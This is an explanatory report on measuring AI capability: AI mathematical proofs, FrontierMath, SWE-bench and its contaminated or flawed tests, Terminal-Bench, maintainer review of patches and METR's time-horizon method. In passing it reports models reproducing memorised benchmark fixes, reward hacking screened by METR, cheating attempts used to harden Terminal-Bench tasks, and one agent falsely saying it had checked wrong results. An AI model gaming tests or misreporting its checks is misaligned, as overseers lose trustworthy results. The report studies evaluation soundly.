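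*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about 440,000 lines and notes that people must still confirm that the theorem in the Lean files is the one in the paper. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), no mathematician had yet checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand. But the two proofs differ at some key steps, and each company published its own formal version, so the result itself would probably be in doubt only if both versions contained a faulty translation.

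### Why solved problems give no success rate

Proofs like these show that an AI system can solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but not how often it can. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not." Tao's doubts about undisclosed attempts and human help in the olympiad results apply here too.

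A list of solved problems doesn't show a model's success rate unless the number of attempts is also reported. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results." Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each solution but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown as saying that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success. The success rate would be 50% if OpenAI had attempted 20 problems and 1% if it had attempted 1,000.

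The solved problems aren't a random sample of mathematics either. Many of the first Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and forgotten, and slight changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, had criticized using it as a benchmark, partly for this reason.

FrontierMath Erdős addresses the selection problem by fixing the list of problems in advance. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 open conjectures, each interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Every model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

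The count changes a lot under other conditions. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the 68, but the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. One of the five was a conjecture from 1931 that Astra had also disproved in the benchmark run, but that solution cost $405, too much to count. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The benchmark result of two out of 68 is a success rate at a known cost, whereas the 17 include solutions by different people and systems with no common budget.

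The highest possible score on a second benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, is unknown even though its list of problems is fixed. It contains 50 unsolved problems whose answers a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. AI had solved three by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

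Tests this hard also do little to compare weaker models. Four models all score zero on FrontierMath Erdős, so it can't rank them. Using Lean makes the test harder still, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of budget while formalizing standard results that Lean's mathematical library lacks.

Open problems don't produce a trend line either. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may train on it, so a fair comparison has to drop that problem. The remaining problems are ones that earlier systems failed to solve, so a much better model could solve a smaller share of them than its predecessor solved of the original list. Evaluators also can't use the time people take to solve the problems to put them on a common scale, because nobody has solved an open problem when it is chosen.

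## How are AI agents tested on repairing real software?

Open-source software projects keep public records of reported bugs, the changes that fixed them and the tests that confirmed each fix. Researchers can turn these records into benchmarks by giving an AI agent a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The best known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench, short for software engineering benchmark.

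### From a bug report to a score

To build *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the requests that maintainers had merged into the project's main version, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the fix, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

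One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Somebody reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The agent receives the report and the old code, but not the tests. It has to find the rule for valid usernames, a text pattern ending in the symbol $. In Python, $ also matches just before a final line break, so Django's developers replaced it with \Z, which matches only at the very end of the text. The agent submits its own fix as a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add.

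A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. For the Django bug, such a test would enter a username that ends in a line break and check that Django refuses it. The second set covers features that already worked and must keep working. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

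Most of the difficulty is in finding what to change. The average project has about 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix adds or removes 33. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose which files to show it, so it couldn't explore the code itself. In almost half the tasks, the program could miss every file that needed editing. Even when given the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

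### How SWE-bench Verified rose and fell

Some of the tasks were nearly impossible, however skilled the agent was. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The reported bug was that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, a solution had to display a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

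OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained a higher proportion of short tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

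Scores on Verified became a standard part of announcements of new models. The record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. By June, the record was 95.5%, held by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to an R&D World (2026) comparison based on the companies' own figures.

By then OpenAI had stopped reporting its scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly in the tests:

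- In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test for the code checker pylint loads a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix with a differently named function fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the report didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

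The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them from the bug report alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, well below Mythos 5's score. Either many of the flaws were less serious than the reviewers thought, or models got the missing details elsewhere.

OpenAI found signs that the details came from training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a new setting called edit_only, which the bug report did not mention as a requirement. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task. Given only the task's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix to Django's username rule, down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another project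 word for word.

These examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the answers. They don't show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI did not publish a count of the affected tasks. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had checked for contamination by comparing scores on bugs fixed before that year with scores on bugs fixed after it began. They found little difference for most models, but scores below 5% could hardly have shown one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent results on 484 of the tasks, now carries the label "Flawed".

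### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and leaves out small edits. The average fix changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need changes to only one or two lines. People also wrote out the requirements for each task and, where necessary, the names that the tests look for, so that a correct solution wouldn't fail because of an unstated detail.

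To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues took the 731 public tasks from projects whose licenses make commercial reuse legally awkward. This protection is weak because the code is still online. They keep another 858 tasks private, along with 276 from code that startups sold to Scale AI. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startup tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of business software, but a model that had seen the public code in training would show a similar gap.

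The public tasks were a useful test of the best models for less than a year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The true rise may have been smaller, because Deng and colleagues had already measured 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mythos 5's score in R&D World's June 2026 comparison is also 80.3%.

OpenAI audited these tasks too. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 of the 731 broken. Experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

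Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% score must come from broken ones. Some of these accept incomplete fixes. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. Memorized fixes probably explain less of the excess than they would on Verified, because OpenAI's earlier search for contamination in Pro found fewer and milder cases.

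### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench avoids some of these problems by using tasks written specifically for agents. The agent works in a terminal, where it controls a computer by typing commands. Each task comes with instructions, an isolated computer environment, a worked solution and tests of the result. The first version had 80 tasks. One was to build the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. Another was to fit a curve to two peaks in a light spectrum. One agent overlooked the units in the data file and reported peaks with negative heights, although it said it had checked the results.

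Terminal-Bench 2.0, released in November 2025 according to Terminal-Bench's *News*, had 89 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes them as ranging from system administration to machine learning. By June 2026, the top two entries on the version 2.1 leaderboard had reached 83.4% and 83.1%, too close to tell which was better.

On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the best score fell to 34.4%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 74 tasks take longer and use more complicated setups, such as networks of several machines, and agents may have to produce a chip design or a formal proof as well as code. The harder tasks also distinguish better between models. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 led the older Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. Agents can use the internet but are told not to look up solutions. To make cheating harder,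 the makers first let an agent try to cheat on each new task, and they grade the finished work in a separate environment.

Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Its makers removed eight tasks, including two that the latest models solved every time and two whose solutions had become public, according to Terminal-Bench. They also repaired 19 tasks and gave agents a uniform limit of eight hours. On this version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 57.9%, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Sol scored only about three points higher than on version 3.0, so most of the later progress comes from better models rather than the revision.

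The latest scores are higher again. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The test has 66 tasks, so the gap between first and third place is about two tasks, which is too small to establish which model is best.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even a sound test suite checks only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with documentation and its own tests.

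METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of its patches, each for a different task, and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had inadequate documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

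That study had only four passing patches, judged by METR's own staff, and it used a basic scaffold and two projects with unusually strict standards. In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the automatic tests.

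The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although their projects had already merged all of them. To allow for this inconsistency between reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with accepted patches for 34% of tasks scored 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 35 points lower than the automatic ones before this adjustment and 24 points lower after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

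Many of the objections concerned style and code quality, but maintainers also found that incomplete tests had passed patches that left the bug in place or broke other code. The tests rarely rejected valid patches in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. A patch that fails a faulty test may also be a bad patch, so this result conflicts less with OpenAI's audit than it seems to.

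METR's evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had set records.

The comparison also disadvantages the agents. Human developers can revise a patch after review, and the study used the final versions of their patches. The agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems. The study measures how much of the agents' work is ready to use after one attempt, and the automatic scores greatly overestimated that amount.

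Newer models show a similar gap. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic score for each model and a stricter score that also requires solutions to meet the benchmark's standards of taste and design. GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than Fable 5 on the basic score (56.8% to 46.5%), but Fable 5 led on the stricter one (29.1% to 15.9%).

### How large a job can an agent handle?

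Fable 5's results from the summer of 2026 range from 29% to 95%, depending on the tasks and the standard of success.

| Benchmark | Fable 5's score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.8% | Terminal-Bench |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | R&D World |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | 46.5% | Ehrenberg |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 33.8% | Terminal-Bench |
| Senior SWE-Bench, with taste and design | 29.1% | Ehrenberg |

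These percentages don't show how large a job Fable 5 can be trusted with. Developers estimated that 196 of the 500 fixes in SWE-bench Verified would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. An agent could therefore score 91% without solving any task estimated to take more than an hour.

Adding longer tasks lowers the score but doesn't solve this problem. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, on which agents use an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. Leading agents solve fewer than 30% of them, but that figure also depends on the choice of tasks. To estimate how large a job an agent can handle, evaluators need to know how long each task takes a person and how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR uses this information to calculate a time horizon.

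## How is the length of a coding task turned into a measure of ability?

METR times skilled people on a wide range of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and estimates the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate falls to 50%. Time horizons can compare a model that only manages tasks of a few seconds with one that completes a day's work, whereas on a single benchmark one of the two would score close to 0% or 100%.

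Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), the interviewer objects that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein, a METR researcher, replies that METR deliberately leaves expertise out of its measure. Other tests already rank problems by how few people can solve them, and models can now solve olympiad problems while still failing at fairly ordinary tasks. By timing people who already have the right background, METR hopes to measure something closer to the number of steps a task requires. Rein describes this reasoning as speculative.

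### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks, 97 of them from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's own collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These problems take people between one minute and 30 hours. In Kwa and colleagues' examples, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine. Using examples to work out how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes.

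Seven more tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR counts as taking eight hours each. In one, the solver gets a language model in which the part that represents words as numbers has been scrambled, and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

The other 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote them because GPT-3 had failed every HCAST task, so the longer tasks could not measure any progress before 2022. They wrote the questions before seeing any model's answers, to avoid favoring or penalizing the models.

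### Timing the people

For the HCAST tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents and received bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others. METR recorded their screens to catch cheating.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicts the agents' results better. In a post for METR on the method's limitations (2026), Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make the measured task lengths about 25% longer.

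In RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, rather than being timed until they finished. An agent passes if it matches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks, using a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, too much to time a two-second task accurately. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that even on 5- to 15-minute tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

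Researchers had no usable human completion times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated how long those tasks would take. Both the measured times and the estimates are rough. METR (2026) analyzed the method's assumptions and found that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

The most debatable choice is to ignore failed attempts. People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues argue that many failures had little to do with the task. Some people lacked a particular skill or got bored, and the bonuses gave them a reason to abandon a hard task for one they were more likely to finish. But some capable people failed because the task was hard, and leaving out their attempts makes the tasks look shorter than they are. This would make the estimates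 of agents' horizons too low. The effect is greatest for long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people who attempted the tasks, counting their failures as they would an agent's. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid these people to spend up to eight hours on each task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the bonuses. Even so, it is a reason not to equate an agent's eight-hour horizon with the reliability of a professional working an eight-hour day.

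### Fitting the curve

Each agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, after reviewers have checked for reward hacking. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks toward 0% on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length has the same effect on the odds of success whether it goes from 10 to 20 minutes or from 4 to 8 hours. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which makes its β about 1.44 times larger but gives the same predictions.

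The method adapts item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. METR instead bases each task's difficulty on how long the task takes humans, so it only has to estimate h and β for each agent. One agent's horizon therefore doesn't depend on how other agents performed.

To find h and β, a program searches for the values that make the agent's actual results most probable. It maximizes the sum, over all tasks, of

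w × [S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P)],

where S is the share of attempts that succeeded, P is the curve's prediction and w is the task's weight. Many tasks are variations on a theme, such as making crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 related tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

This procedure heavily penalizes a curve that assigns a high probability to the wrong outcome. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the agent fails, the failure contributes ln(0.001), or −6.9, compared with −0.7 for a failure at even odds. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now drop more steeply.

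METR also made a mistake in fitting the curves. Until March 2026, its program penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### GPT-5 as an example

METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdko reported on the forum LessWrong. These two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve. At 25 minutes the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

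β = ln 4 / (log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565.

Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of failure by e^0.565, or about 1.76. For a 30-minute task, the exponent is −0.565 × 2.19, or about −1.24, so P is 1 / (1 + 0.29), or 78%.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
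| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

The predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. An eight-hour task is 3.5 times as long as GPT-5's horizon, yet the curve still gives the model about a quarter chance of success. In other subjects, the link between length and success can be too weak for the method to work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, β is below 0.25, so that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

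The curve looks more precise than the evidence supports. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon runs from 1 to 4.5 hours, and the interval for its 80% horizon runs from 8 to 65 minutes. These intervals are wide partly because few tasks had lengths near GPT-5's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks estimated to take between one and four hours.

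### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, METR plots the horizon of each new model against its release date, using only models that were among the best available at the time. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date in days)

The horizon doubles each time log₂ h rises by 1, so the doubling time is 1/b days. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

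Comparing the earliest and latest models gives a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, which is about one every 190 days. The regression gives a slightly different answer because it also uses the models in between.

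The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon because the models' horizons share many errors. If METR chose unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long. If all the human times were double what they should be, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This is a real possibility, since most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times.

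The slope also matters much more for forecasts than the starting horizon does. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, it would take 4.8 years to get from there to one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from half of o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to that forecast, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

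### Why 50%?

A success rate of 50% is too low for most practical purposes, but the 50% horizon is the easiest to measure. Near the middle of the curve, an agent often succeeds and often fails, and a few faulty tasks make little difference. The 50% horizon is also one of the two numbers that METR fits directly.

METR derives the 80% horizon from the same curve, so it isn't an independent measurement. For the models in the original study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but it doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Kwa warns in a post that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at hard tasks, because those successes flatten the fitted curve.

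This suite can't reliably measure time horizons at higher success rates. Extending the GPT-5 curve gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, but hardly any data supports that number because it falls in a gap between METR's shortest tasks and most of the HCAST tasks.

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time would fail only about three of them, and a less varied suite might not include the kind of task it fails. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

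### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. An agent can also run for a long time without achieving much. In the discussion under tdko's post, one commenter questioned Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 30 hours of continuous software engineering, when METR had put its horizon at just under two hours. The commenter noted that anyone can keep a model running for 30 hours by making it generate text very slowly. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's is the agent's running time and METR's is based on how long tasks take people.

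GPT-5 completed some tasks much longer than its 50% horizon and failed some much shorter ones, so the horizon is not the length of the longest task an agent can do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes it that way before giving the correct method. Even on tasks near the horizon, GPT-5 rarely had an even chance of success, since it either always solved or never solved about two thirds of them. Someone who knows which kinds of task an agent handles well can therefore predict its success much better than the curve can.

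METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is one whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

The human times also reflect people who are new to a project rather than experts who already know it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repairs from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates on these repairs fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only a handful of repairs, but a horizon is clearly a better guide to replacing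 a newcomer's time than an experienced colleague's.

An eight-hour horizon would not mean that an agent could do every job with an eight-hour day, or half of all jobs. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done by operating a computer by sight. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Some work is only worth handing over if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and someone still has to write the instructions and check the results. Kwa therefore warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate.

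### What changed in version 1.1

By the end of 2025, the best models were succeeding on most of the suite, and METR needed more long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed METR's quality checks and removing 15 others. It also revised the definition or human time of another 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat.

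METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch had little effect on the results. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

The new tasks had a larger effect. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes (the original estimate, rounded slightly differently) to 214, although the model had not changed. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose, the estimated trend since 2023 became steeper. Most of the new horizons were within the old confidence intervals, but the shifts show how much a horizon depends on which tasks METR includes. A version 1.0 figure for one model shouldn't be compared with a version 1.1 figure for another.

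METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its trend line, which starts in 2019, still uses the old estimates for them.

The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

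## How fast have time horizons grown, and why are they now hard to measure?

Between February 2019 and February 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured grew from about two seconds to about twelve hours. Growth seems to have sped up since 2023. The newest horizons are the least certain, because the best models now complete most of METR's tasks, and few of the remaining tasks are long enough to show where the models start to fail.

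### From seconds to hours

The table gives the horizons of six leading models. GPT-2's comes from the original suite and the others from version 1.1. The last column is the upper end of the confidence interval divided by the lower end, so a larger number means a less certain estimate.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Not re-tested | – |
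| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

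METR published the figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 in January 2026, before it corrected its curve-fitting mistake, so the corrected horizons of the recent models are somewhat shorter. The figures for Opus 4.6 include the correction and come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

The time horizon grew about 105-fold in the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, doubling about every seven months. It then grew about 206-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every four and a half months.

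The first of these rates depends on a very rough figure for GPT-2. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that the overall trend would look much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. That is true of a line fitted to many models, but the GPT-2 figure matters more when comparing the two periods. If GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds and GPT-4's was at the top of its interval, the horizon doubled about every five months in both periods, and growth did not speed up. That combination is unlikely, but the case for an acceleration depends heavily on a few early measurements.

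### How long a doubling takes

METR estimates doubling times by fitting a line to all the leading models in a period. The estimates differ by more than a factor of two, depending on the starting year and the task suite.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 1.0 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162 to 223 days | 3.6 times |
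| Since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129 to 211 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 1.0 | 109 days (3.6 months) | Not given | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | Not given | 17 times |

Adding models from 2025 lowered METR's estimate of the doubling time from 207 days in the original study to 196 days. Both figures round up to the "seven months" that people usually quote.

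On both suites, the doubling time is shorter when measured from a later year, as it would be if growth were accelerating. But the periods since 2024 contain few models, and METR gives no confidence intervals for them. The change of suite alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although most of the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. METR had no rigid rule for choosing which tasks to add.

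A reanalysis from late November 2026 tested how much these results depend on the human times. METR treats each task's length as known exactly, even when only one person finished the task or nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those lengths through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved much more:

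- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than the people who did the easy tasks would have needed. Recent models' time horizons would then be underestimated relative to older models', and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

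### The ceiling at 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its results page. The same update added a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model solved about half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 44 percentage points either way. METR's curve also uses results on shorter tasks, but these stop helping once a model solves most of them. The horizon then lies beyond most of the data, and its position depends on how steeply the curve falls.

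Suppose a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is 13.7 hours if the curve's steepness, β, is 0.5, but 9.9 hours if β is 0.6 and 22 hours if β is 0.4. Evaluators can tell which is right only by testing the model on long tasks that it sometimes fails.

Opus 4.6 was the first model for which this became a serious problem. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours. The correction of 3 March 2026 lowered that estimate to about 12 hours, although the agent's runs had not changed. The 2.5-hour difference is longer than GPT-5's whole horizon on the original suite, but it is small compared with Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

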